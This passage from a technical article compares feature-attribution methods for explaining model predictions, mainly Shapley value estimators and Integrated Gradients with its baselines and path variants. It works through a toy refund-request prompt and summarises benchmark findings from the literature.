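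Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, call this choice of probabilities heuristic. Their alternative, Leverage SHAP, draws the number of features to keep, with every number from 1 to M − 1 equally likely, and then draws a set of that size. They prove that a number of runs growing roughly as M log M brings the surrogate's squared error close to the lowest possible, and they use this to bound the error in the scores. In their experiments, Leverage SHAP's error was about half that of the SHAP library's optimized Kernel SHAP.

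### Sampling orders, and a correct total with wrong scores

Permutation sampling estimates the average over orders directly. It draws an order at random, adds the features one by one, records each change in the output, and repeats. Each order gives a credit for every feature and needs M − 1 runs of the model, in addition to the runs for the empty and full prompts. The SHAP library can also run each order backward, so that a feature added early in one pass is added late in the other.

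Suppose the analyst stops after one order and its reverse:

| Order | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B, D | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| D, B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Estimate | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |

The total is correct, but A and B look as useless as D. Any order would give the correct total, because the successive changes always add up to the difference between the outputs for the full and empty prompts. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the sample is large enough.

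Mayer and Wüthrich prove that one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values if no interaction involves more than two features. The refund request has the three-way term −12abc. The pair of orders splits 12ac and 12bc correctly, but it splits −12abc into −6, −6 and 0 instead of −4 for each feature, which causes the entire error.

The six orders of A, B and C form three such pairs, which give A, B and C estimates of (0, 6, 6), (0, 0, 12) and (6, 0, 6). Only the average of all three pairs gives the right answer. C's estimate from one random pair has a standard deviation of 2.8, compared with 4 from two independent orders, which take nearly the same amount of computation. Averaging 100 random pairs reduces the standard deviation to about 0.28. Kernel SHAP's sampling error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Mayer and Wüthrich derive a formula for that error, which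 was already accurate at 256 samples in a four-feature example with 1,000 repetitions. An analyst can therefore report error bars with sampled scores. Here, they would have revealed the problem after a few pairs.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why reversal helps in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. They split any value function into an even part and an odd part. Each mask has a complement, which keeps exactly the features the mask removes. The even part is the average of the two masks' scores, and the odd part is half the difference between those scores. The mask that keeps A and C scores 12 and its complement, which keeps B and D, scores 0, so the even part is (12 + 0)/2 = 6 and the odd part is (12 − 0)/2 = 6.

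Shapley values depend only on the odd part. For every case in which a feature joins a set S, there is a mirror case in which it joins all the other features outside S. The even part changes by equal and opposite amounts in the two cases, and both have the same weight, so the changes cancel. Sampling each mask along with its complement lets a regression fit the odd part without interference from the even part.

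A better-fitting surrogate can also reduce the error. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds products of mask entries to Kernel SHAP's regression, so the surrogate can represent interactions like 12ac directly. But the number of possible products grows quickly. OddSHAP, a method by Fumagalli and colleagues, uses decision trees to pick the most important odd interactions and includes only those in the regression.

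Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight explanation tasks, with about 100 runs of the model per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.50, followed by RegressionMSR at 2.62, Leverage SHAP at 3.25 and permutation sampling at 5.62. RegressionMSR fits decision trees to the sampled scores and then corrects the remaining error. On the one text task, movie-review excerpts of 14 tokens, it did slightly better than OddSHAP, and both had less than a tenth of permutation sampling's mean squared error. Fumagalli and colleagues also found that too many interactions lead to overfitting, and they warn that sampling complements isn't guaranteed to beat independent sampling.

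All these estimators fix their sampling plan before the first run of the explained model. *ShaplEIG* (2026) proposes choosing each mask based on the results so far. It keeps a statistical model of the value function and next runs the mask expected to most reduce uncertainty about the Shapley values. The method needs few such runs, but the calculations between them are slow. In tests reported in *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), a single explanation with 2,048 runs took up to 23 hours. That paper's own version, also called ShapleyOG, models only the odd part of the value function and updates its settings less often. It was 233 to 1,634 times faster, with similar accuracy overall.

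Adaptive selection is more worthwhile when the explained model is slow to respond. Rundel and colleagues found that, for the same total computing time, ShapleyOG performed better on average than the other methods once a run took a tenth of a second, while OddSHAP was faster at a hundredth of a second. A large language model usually needs longer than a tenth of a second, which favours ShapleyOG. But on their one language task, ShapleyOG's average rank was only 2.9 with 256 runs, improving to 1.7 with 8,192. That task had 14 features, so 16,384 runs would have given the exact answer.

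### Using the structure of a model or a text

Some estimators are faster because they use more information about the model. TreeSHAP uses the splits and leaves of a decision tree, or a collection of trees, to compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. It needs access to the trees themselves, so it cannot be used on a language model behind a text interface. Versions of TreeSHAP also differ in their value function. Mayer and Wüthrich attribute the usual discrepancy between TreeSHAP and the sampling methods to a conditional value function, whereas Fumagalli and colleagues used an interventional version of TreeSHAP to compute the correct answers for their benchmark. GradientSHAP, another variant of SHAP, needs gradients and is closer to Integrated Gradients.

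For text, the SHAP library offers a partition explainer, which computes Owen values by averaging only over orders in which the members of a group are added one after another. The analyst supplies the groups as a tree, or lets the library build one by joining neighbouring tokens. With a balanced tree, the number of runs grows with the square of the number of features, so twenty features need hundreds of runs instead of a million.

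The drawback is that the grouping affects the scores. If the tree pairs A with B and C with D, the Owen values are 3, 3, 6 and 0. The two sentences about the broken blender now share 6 points, as much as one of them would get if it were the only one. If the customer had written the sentences in the order A, C, B, D, and the tree had paired A with C and B with D, the values would be 3 for A, 0 for B, 9 for C and 0 for D. B would get nothing because it is always added either before both A and C or after both. Yet under the toy rule, the order of the sentences does not affect the model's output, and A and B are still interchangeable. A zero from the partition explainer may therefore result from how the tree groups the sentences.

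| Estimator | Access needed | Runs for M features | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All masks | Queries | 2ᴹ | Exact Shapley values |
| Permutation sampling | Queries | About M per order | Estimate |
| Kernel SHAP | Queries | Chosen by the analyst | Estimate |
| Leverage SHAP | Queries | About M log M for its guarantee | Estimate |
| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | Computed from the tree structure | Exact for its value function |
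| Partition explainer | Queries and a grouping | About M² with a balanced tree | Owen values |

For a prompt of up to ten sentences, it is often practical to run every mask, and the choice of estimator then doesn't matter. Longer prompts need sampling or larger features. Methods such as SentenceSHAP reduce the number of features by scoring sentences instead of tokens.

### Filling in what is missing

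Deleting a sentence leaves a usable prompt, but most models of tabular data can't run with a column missing, so the analyst has to fill in the missing values. There are two main ways to do this. An interventional value function draws the values from the data without regard to the features kept, while a conditional one draws them from cases that match those features. Sarpong and Commey give formulas for both and point out that the two functions agree only if the features are independent.

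The 2017 SHAP paper contains both the conditional and the interventional versions. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), Lundberg and Lee first defined SHAP with conditional expectations. Because these are hard to compute, their practical methods assumed independent features, which amounts to using the interventional version and changes what the scores mean.

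Suppose a lender's model has two inputs. x₁ is 1 for a high income and 0 for a low one, and x₂ is 1 for a rich neighbourhood and 0 for a poor one. Each is 1 half the time, and the two agree in 90% of cases. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the neighbourhood. One applicant has a high income and lives in a rich neighbourhood.

| Features kept | Interventional value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
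| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income only | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbourhood only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score for income** | **0.5** | **0.3** |
| **Score for neighbourhood** | **0** | **0.2** |

The conditional score for the neighbourhood is ½(0.9 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.2, although the model never uses the neighbourhood. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because a feature the model ignores can still be informative about its output, and here knowing the neighbourhood changes the expected output.

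Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2020), in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI*, regard the conditional score as a mistake. They argue that SHAP explains a model, whose inputs an experimenter can set at will. Setting the neighbourhood to "rich" does not raise anybody's income, so income should still be drawn from its overall distribution. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's approximation is the right quantity, and changing SHAP to fit its original definition more closely makes it worse.

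Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), including Lundberg and Lee, reply in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and conditional scores depends on the purpose. They favor interventional scores in lending, because an applicant who wants a better decision gains nothing from changing an entry the model ignores. Conditional scores suit a biologist looking for genes related to a disease. If several genes rise and fall together, the trained model may rely on one of them almost by accident, and the biologist still wants to see the others in the explanation.

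The disagreement is greatest when the two features always match. The models f = x₁, f = x₂ and f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give the same output for every real applicant. For the applicant above, the interventional scores for x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0 under the first model, 0 and 0.5 under the second, and 0.25 each under the third. The conditional scores are 0.25 each under all three. The interventional method can distinguish the models only by testing combinations that never occur, such as a high income in a poor neighbourhood. A model's behaviour there may be arbitrary because its training data had no such cases.

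Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the question is which inputs a given model uses, and Chen and colleagues largely agree with them there. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses neighbourhood should choose interventional scores. But a score of 0 for neighbourhood doesn't rule out that the model disadvantages poor neighbourhoods, because income can carry nearly the same information.

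The issue returns with prompts when a language model writes replacements for removed sentences. Suppose customers who mention the parcel's colour tend to write thorough letters that also give the date. A replacement for C written to fit D would then often restate the 30 days, and D would get credit for the effect of a sentence the language model had added. Deleting C without replacing it avoids this, and a prompt with a sentence missing is usually still ordinary text.

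### Objections to Shapley values

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures*, argue that neither value function is satisfactory. Conditional scores can credit features the model doesn't use, and interventional scores depend on unrealistic inputs. Fixing these problems requires further assumptions, such as a causal account of how the features are related. They also question whether the axioms suit models, because the axioms describe how to divide a payment fairly, and a model's features are not owed payment.

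Some of these problems can be addressed. An analyst who first decides what question to answer can usually choose between the value functions. Linearity is useful in practice because the scores for an average of several models are the average of their scores. Grouping duplicates before scoring also prevents repetition from shifting credit, provided that the analyst can recognise them. But one number per feature can't show an interaction. A and B are substitutes in the model that produced the scores 2, 2, 8 and 0, yet a model with no interactions, v = 2a + 2b + 8c, has exactly the same scores.

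Kumar and colleagues also object that Shapley values don't help people decide what to change. For example, Lundberg and Lee's sickness score is 2 when fever and cough are both present, and each symptom has a Shapley value of 1. Curing the cough would raise the score to 5, though a reader might expect the positive Shapley value to mean that the score would fall. Cough's value of 1 is the average of its effect when added first (+5) and when added second (−3). The reply is that a Shapley value was never meant to forecast the effect of a single change, which the analyst can find by running the model. That is a fair defence of the method, but not of reports that present the scores as advice.

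Huang and Marques-Silva, in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), compare Shapley values with a logical definition of relevance. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant if it belongs to no such set. They show that an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a Shapley value of 0.

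A model with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, is enough to see how. If x₁ is 1, the output is 1. If x₁ is 0, the output is 4 when x₂ is 0 and 0 when x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. The average output over all inputs is 1.5. It is 1 when only x₁ is known and 0.5 when only x₂ is known. The Shapley values are

φ₁ = ½(1 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0,

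φ₂ = ½(0.5 − 1.5) + ½(1 − 1) = −0.5.

The feature that determines the output gets a Shapley value of zero, and the irrelevant feature gets the entire difference between the output and its average. The inputs are independent, so the choice between conditional and interventional values can't explain this result.

The usual reply is that the two standards measure different things. The scores correctly divide the difference between this output and the average output among the features, but they are not meant to show which features guarantee the result. To show that, the value function can be 1 if the kept features guarantee the output and 0 otherwise, which gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) takes a similar approach, changing the value function and keeping Shapley's formula. The counterexamples therefore show that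 the common reading of a zero score as "the model did not need this feature" is wrong, but they do not refute the formula.

That reading is safe only if adding a feature can never lower the target score. Gains and losses then can't cancel, so an exact Shapley value of 0 means the feature makes no difference under any mask. The refund request meets this condition, so D's zero does mean that D never changes the score. If the customer had added "I may have dropped it", the condition would probably fail.

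## Integrated Gradients: adding up gradients along a path

Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline, moves every feature in a straight line to its actual value, and uses gradients to add up each feature's effect on the output along the way. For the refund request, the scores sum to 12, as the Shapley values do. But the two methods' individual scores are guaranteed to match only under a condition that there is no reason to expect a real language model to meet.

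### Saturation

In a linear model, a feature's contribution to the output is its slope times its value. An attribution method called gradient times input does the same calculation for a deep network, using the network's slopes at the current input.

The method fails when the output levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x),

where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, returns a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays there. At x = 2 the slope is 0, so gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Yet x is the only feature, and the output is 1 higher than at x = 0. This is called saturation.

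Integrated Gradients also uses the slopes along the path from the baseline to the input. Between the baseline 0 and the input 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the distance and 0 for the second, so it averages ½. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the whole rise in the output.

The refund request has the same problem. Let a, b and c take any value from 0 to 1, so that a sentence can be partly present. In v = 12c(a + b − ab), the slope for a is 12c(1 − b). With the full prompt, b = 1, so the slope is 0. Gradient times input gives A, B, C and D scores of 0, 0, 12 and 0, as leave-one-out does. The two methods agree because v is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so the slope equals the effect of a deletion. Sundararajan and colleagues note that LIME can fail in a similar way if its neighbourhood lies entirely within a flat region.

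### The formula and its axioms

For a model F, an input x and a baseline x′, the score of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope of the model's output with respect to the feature along the line, and the factor in front is the difference between the feature's input and baseline values.

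Sundararajan and colleagues chose the method for its axioms because they didn't trust empirical tests. If a score falls after someone removes the top-ranked pixels, the cause may be the attribution, the model or the unnatural picture left behind, and they found no test that could separate these. Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom, all familiar from Shapley values, along with three others:

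- Sensitivity: if the input and baseline differ in one feature only and the outputs differ, that feature gets a nonzero score.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores, however their internals differ.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

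Plain gradients fail sensitivity, as the ReLU example shows. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation fail implementation invariance because they pass finite differences back through the network instead of gradients. The chain rule ensures that backpropagation gives the same gradients for a function however the network implements it, but the rule does not hold for finite differences.

Completeness has a short proof. Let h(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output along the line. By the chain rule,

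h′(α) = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ.

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), which is F(x) − F(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores.

The 2017 paper's proof of completeness assumes only that the model is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that these conditions are too weak. Cantor's staircase function meets both and rises from 0 to 1, yet its slope is 0 almost everywhere. They prove completeness for functions with bounded steepness that are differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

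Completeness lets scores be reported as shares of the prediction. For one molecule that a chemistry network classified as active, Sundararajan and colleagues report that pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score and all other pairs −3%. They also applied the method to a network that predicts the type of answer a question calls for. The scores mostly highlighted sensible phrases such as "how many", but they also showed that the network treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

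### The refund request, with sentences fading in

Take the empty prompt as the baseline and let a, b and c rise together, so that all three equal t at each point of the path. The slope for A is 12t(1 − t), and its average from t = 0 to t = 1 is

12 · (½ − ⅓) = 2.

B has the same slope, so it also gets 2. The slope for C is 12(2t − t²), which averages 12 · (1 − ⅓) = 8. D gets 0. These scores are the same as the Shapley values.

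Nobody can solve the integral by hand for a real network, so software approximates it by averaging the gradient at several points along the path. With four equal steps and the gradient taken at the midpoint of each (t = ⅛, ⅜, ⅝ and ⅞), the scores are already close to the exact values.

| Calculation | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 steps, middle of each | 2.06 | 2.06 | 8.06 | 0 | 12.19 |
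| 4 steps, end of each | 1.88 | 1.88 | 9.38 | 0 | 13.13 |
| 20 steps, end of each | 2.00 | 2.00 | 8.30 | 0 | 12.29 |

The true sum is 12, so the excess of 0.19 in the second row is numerical error. An analyst can run this check on any model, because it needs only two more outputs, for the input and the baseline. The formula in the 2017 paper takes the gradient at the end of each step, which is much less accurate here. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model because that model was highly nonlinear.

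Passing the check doesn't guarantee accurate scores, because errors can cancel. For f = x₁³ − x₂³ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), a single step using the gradient at the midpoint gives scores of 0.75 and −0.75. The correct scores are 1 and −1, but both pairs sum to 0. A better test is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual scores change.

### The same prompts with different scores

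Now consider another model of the refund request:

g = 12c(a² + b² − a²b²).

Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, g gives the same output as the original rule for all sixteen masks, so no customer could tell the two models apart by sending prompts. But Integrated Gradients gives scores of 3.2, 3.2, 5.6 and 0 for g. The slope for A is now 24(t² − t⁴), which averages 24 · (⅓ − ⅕) = 3.2.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives a rule that explains the difference. When a model is a product of powers of the features' distances from the baseline, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents. In 12a²c, for example, A gets 8 and C gets 4. In −12a²b²c, A and B get −4.8 each and C gets −2.4. Shapley values divide each of these terms equally among its features, whatever the exponents. The two methods therefore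 agree when no exponent exceeds 1, as in the original rule.

Higher powers can even reverse the ranking. For any given mask, the four models below all give the same output, so each has Shapley values of 2, 2, 8 and 0.

| Model | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12c(a + b − ab) | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 12c(a² + b² − a²b²) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 12c(a¹⁰ + b¹⁰ − a¹⁰b¹⁰) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 12c¹⁰(a + b − ab) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 11.82 | 0 |

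Lundstrom and Razaviyayn regard dividing credit in proportion to the exponents as an advantage. If a model computes x¹⁰⁰y, they find it naive to credit x and y equally. That is reasonable for quantities such as a dose or a temperature, where intermediate values exist and matter. But a sentence is either in the prompt or not, so the exponent has no effect on the model's output for any real prompt.

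Implementation invariance does not prevent this, because it applies only to networks that give the same output for every numerical input. The original rule and g differ at a = ½, even though no real input contains half a sentence. Integrated Gradients measures how the output builds up as all the sentences are scaled from zero to full strength. Its scores therefore depend partly on behaviour at intermediate strengths, which is irrelevant if the question is what difference a sentence's presence makes.

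The original rule is a special case in which the intermediate points have a meaning. Its value at a = b = c = t is the average output over prompts in which each sentence is kept independently with probability t. When a language model receives embeddings at half strength, its output is a by-product of training on whole words, not an average of this kind.

A third way to write the refund rule, v = 12c · max(a, b), violates the condition in Lerma and Lucas's proof, because the maximum has no well-defined slope where a and b are equal, and they are equal at every point of the path. Replacing the maximum with a smooth approximation gives scores of 3, 3, 6 and 0. A program that calculates it as ReLU(a − b) + b, and treats the slope of ReLU at 0 as 0, gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 6. Writing it as ReLU(b − a) + a swaps those two scores. With real embeddings, ties along a whole path are unlikely.

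### Choosing a baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, because the attribution scores then add up to approximately the output for the input being explained. They also say the baseline should contain no signal. For example, an image of a microscope with tiny, carefully chosen changes can produce an output of zero for "elephant", but if it were used as the baseline, the attribution scores would partly reflect the microscope and those changes.

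With their usual baseline for images, an all-black picture, a black pixel always gets a score of 0 because it does not differ from the baseline. This is a known weakness. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a model that recognises a blackbird by its black pixels.

When the baseline has some content, the scores are relative to that content. If the baseline for the refund request is a prompt that already contains C, then c stays at 1 along the whole path, so C gets 0, and A and B get 6 each. These scores are correct, but they apply to the question of why the shop should pay this customer rather than one who gave only the date.

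Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the zero embedding they use for text, unlike a black image, isn't a valid input. But they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so zero naturally represents a word with no importance. Other researchers use the embedding of a special token, such as the padding token, which fills up short texts, or the mask token, which marks a hidden word that models such as BERT learn to guess in training. In *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, Enguehard (2023) prefers the mask token because its embedding is trained to stand in for any word. The padding embedding is untrained, so it could happen to lie close to the embedding of a word with a definite meaning.

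Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, treat the baseline as a setting to tune. For a RoBERTa-based model that rates how goal-directed a text is, they tested zeros, the mask token, the padding token and the mean of all the model's word embeddings. Each time, they left the markers for the start and end of the text unchanged so that these would score 0.

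### Averaging over baselines

When no single baseline is convincing, the analyst can average the scores from several. For the earlier example f = x₁x₂ with input (1, 1), averaging over the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) gives x₁ a score of ¼ and x₂ a score of ¾. Completeness still holds in a modified form: the averaged scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines.

Expected Gradients, which Lundstrom and colleagues credit to Erion and co-workers, uses training examples as baselines. Calculating a full path for each one would be slow, so the method repeatedly picks a random baseline and a random point on the line between that baseline and the input. It multiplies the gradient at that point by the difference between the input and the baseline, then averages the results over all the draws. GradientSHAP works the same way. The version in Captum, an attribution library for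 PyTorch, also adds random noise to the input.

GradientSHAP depends on intermediate points, as Integrated Gradients does, so it may not give Shapley values despite its name. For model g, with the empty prompt as the only baseline and no added noise, it converges to 3.2, 3.2, 5.6 and 0 instead of the Shapley values. Random sampling is useful when there are many baselines to cover, but inefficient when there is only one. For the original refund rule, C's score from 50 random points has a standard deviation of about 0.5, whereas four evenly spaced points gave an error of 0.06.

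### How unique is the method?

Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but completeness holds for any sufficiently smooth path, and each path gives its own scores. A method that adds up gradients along a path is called a path method. Shapley values are an average of path methods, with one path for each order of adding the sentences. Each of these paths adds one sentence at a time, so it passes only through prompts that a person could write, except while a sentence is fading in.

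Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. They acknowledged that averages over several paths, including Shapley values, also satisfy the axioms. In their example, the function is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number along the line from baseline to input, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

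Both claims are false as stated. The first relies on a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing the cost of a project, where greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues explain that the theorem doesn't apply to neural networks, because their output can fall as well as rise. A route that doubles back satisfies the axioms but can give a feature a negative score even when the output never decreases as the features move from baseline to input. Adding an axiom that forbids such scores repairs the claim by leaving only methods that average over routes on which no feature reverses direction.

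Lerma and Lucas refuted the second claim. Symmetry preservation restricts the path only when two features have the same starting value and the same ending value. They constructed a symmetry-preserving method that follows a straight line in those cases and a curve in others, though they call it artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. Their objection has little force for presence scores like those in the refund request, where every feature goes from 0 to 1, but it does apply to embeddings, whose coordinates start and end at different values.

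Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap by adding an axiom that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the scores. Among methods that use a path on which no feature reverses direction, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation. They also prove that three other sets of axioms single out Integrated Gradients. One set includes proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features. They admit that this requirement seems more natural for dividing costs than for explaining models, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Whether to choose Integrated Gradients over Shapley values still depends on whether one accepts the additional axioms.

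Sundararajan and colleagues also had a practical objection to Shapley values: mixing parts of the input with parts of the baseline can produce combinations unlike anything in the training data. When the parts are sentences, this objection applies more to Integrated Gradients, because deleting a sentence usually leaves ordinary text, while an embedding at 40% strength doesn't correspond to any text. The stronger practical argument for Integrated Gradients is that it needs the same few hundred gradient calculations to score four sentences or four hundred.

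### Between two words there is no text

The line between the embeddings of "broken" and the padding token normally passes through no other word's embedding. Sanyal and Ren (2021) argue in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* that gradients at these in-between points can be misleading because the model never saw such inputs in training.

Discretized Integrated Gradients bends the path so that it passes near real words. From the current word, it searches the nearest neighbours for a suitable next word. It then adjusts any coordinate of that word that doesn't lie between the original embedding and the baseline, so that no coordinate reverses direction, and repeats the search from there. The adjusted points are close to words but don't match them exactly. For DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT, on the movie-review dataset SST-2, the average distance to the nearest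 word fell from 0.344 to 0.229.

Sanyal and Ren tested three models on three sentiment datasets and reported that their method did best in eight of the nine combinations. They used three measures. Comprehensiveness here is the fall in the predicted probability after removing the top 20% of words, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those words. The third measure is a version of comprehensiveness based on log-probabilities. Their claim is somewhat generous, because on BERT a simpler method had better sufficiency on every dataset.

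Enguehard repeated the comparison with the mask token as the baseline. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) for DistilBERT on SST-2. The Discretized figures are for the variant both papers tested.

| Method | Padding baseline (Sanyal and Ren) | Mask baseline (Enguehard) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.216 | 0.303 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.248 | 0.445 |
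| Discretized Integrated Gradients | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential Integrated Gradients | not tested | 0.473 |

Gradient times input doesn't use a baseline, and its result is the same in both papers, which suggests that the two tests were nearly identical for this model. Changing the baseline improved ordinary Integrated Gradients far more than bending the path had. Across all of Enguehard's models, datasets and measures, the ordinary method beat the discretized one in 26 of 27 comparisons. Distance from real words may still matter, but these results give little reason to think it was the main problem.

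Enguehard instead attributed the trouble to fading all the words at once, as ordinary Integrated Gradients does, because the intermediate sentences may then mean something quite different from the original. Sequential Integrated Gradients fades one word at a time and keeps the others intact. It did better than ordinary Integrated Gradients in 23 of the 27 comparisons.

Enguehard points out that completeness holds for each word separately: before a final rescaling, a word's score equals the output for the full sentence minus the output with that word masked. This is leave-one-out with a mask token in place of deletion, so the method is less novel than it looks. One extra run of the model per word would give the same ranking without any gradients. The method's good results are also less surprising, since comprehensiveness measures what happens when words are masked. For the refund request,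 the method would give scores of 0, 0, 12 and 0, with A and B again scoring 0 because they are redundant with each other.

The sequential method's scores don't add up to the total either. For BERT on SST-2, their sum missed the difference between the outputs for the sentence and a fully masked version by 4.82, compared with 0.304 for Integrated Gradients with the same 50 steps. Raising Integrated Gradients to 250 steps cut its gap to 0.055 but barely changed its test results. A smaller gap therefore doesn't make a better explanation, though checking the gap is useful for catching faulty calculations. The sequential method is also slow because every word needs its own path. Explaining BERT's predictions for 2,000 long movie reviews took about five days on one graphics processor.

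### Later paths

Most other work on paths concerns images, where straight lines tend to produce speckled maps. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the model's gradients to choose the route, moving the features with the smallest slopes first. Features that play identical roles and have the same values move together, so they still get equal scores. In the refund request, this rule would bring in A and B first, while C is nearly absent and the slopes for A and B are close to 0. By avoiding steep regions, the route would also miss the region where A and B have an effect. C would come last and collect almost all of the 12 points.

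Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use a path that depends on the image instead. They split the difference between image and baseline into layers using singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, and bring in the strongest layers first. These usually contain the large shapes, while the weakest contain fine texture and noise. With their default setting, the strongest layer fades in over the first 40% of the path, and a layer half as strong fades in between 30% and 70%. If the overlap between layers is set to its maximum, the path becomes a straight line.

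Kim and colleagues report cleaner maps and better results on image benchmarks, with one added decomposition per image. They caution that choosing the layers optimally doesn't guarantee that the scores match what the model does. They also note that the coarse-to-fine order works best for natural images. A table of token embeddings has no obvious equivalent of large shapes and fine texture.

The original Integrated Gradients method has performed well on text. Aghababaei and colleagues compared it with Sequential Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and GradientSHAP on their RoBERTa-based model and chose it because it combined accuracy with moderate computation. They had already ruled out the discretized version because it required a lot of computation and did not consistently improve results on RoBERTa.

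*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) does not use a fixed path, and it scores a language model's internal components rather than the words of its input. The method learns a ranking of the components by gradient descent. Each training step keeps a different number of top-ranked components active and adjusts the scores to preserve the model's behaviour. The paper proves that after a single step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are a weighted form of Integrated Gradients, up to a constant shift. Further steps improve on these scores by optimising directly for the result the analyst wants.

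The method scored 5.6 on the leaderboard of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well the top-ranked components reproduce a model's behaviour. The runner-up scored 1.95. In Arora and colleagues' own tests, the method also beat Integrated Gradients and Expected Gradients by a statistically significant margin. The benchmark's measure has no upper limit, and a random ranking scores about 0.25, so the ratio of the two leaderboard scores is a poor guide to how much better the ranking is.

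## Why the methods disagree and how to choose between them

For the refund request, the methods give four different sets of scores for the same sixteen prompts. The original rule is f = 12c(a + b − ab). The second model, g = 12c(a² + b² − a²b²), gives the same output as f for every real prompt.

| Method | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| LIME, all masks, equal weight | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
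| Shapley values | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients on f | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients on g | 3.2 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 0 | 12 |

Leave-one-out, equal-weight LIME and Shapley values all score a sentence by taking a weighted average of how much it adds to each set of the other three sentences. They differ only in the weights. The table below shows the total weight for each set size, which is split equally among the sets of that size.

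| Other sentences present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| LIME, equal weight | 1/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Adding sentence A changes the model's output only when the sentences already present are {C} or {C, D}. Equal-weight LIME gives each of these sets a weight of 1/8, compared with 1/12 for Shapley values and 0 for leave-one-out, so A scores 3, 2 and 0 respectively.

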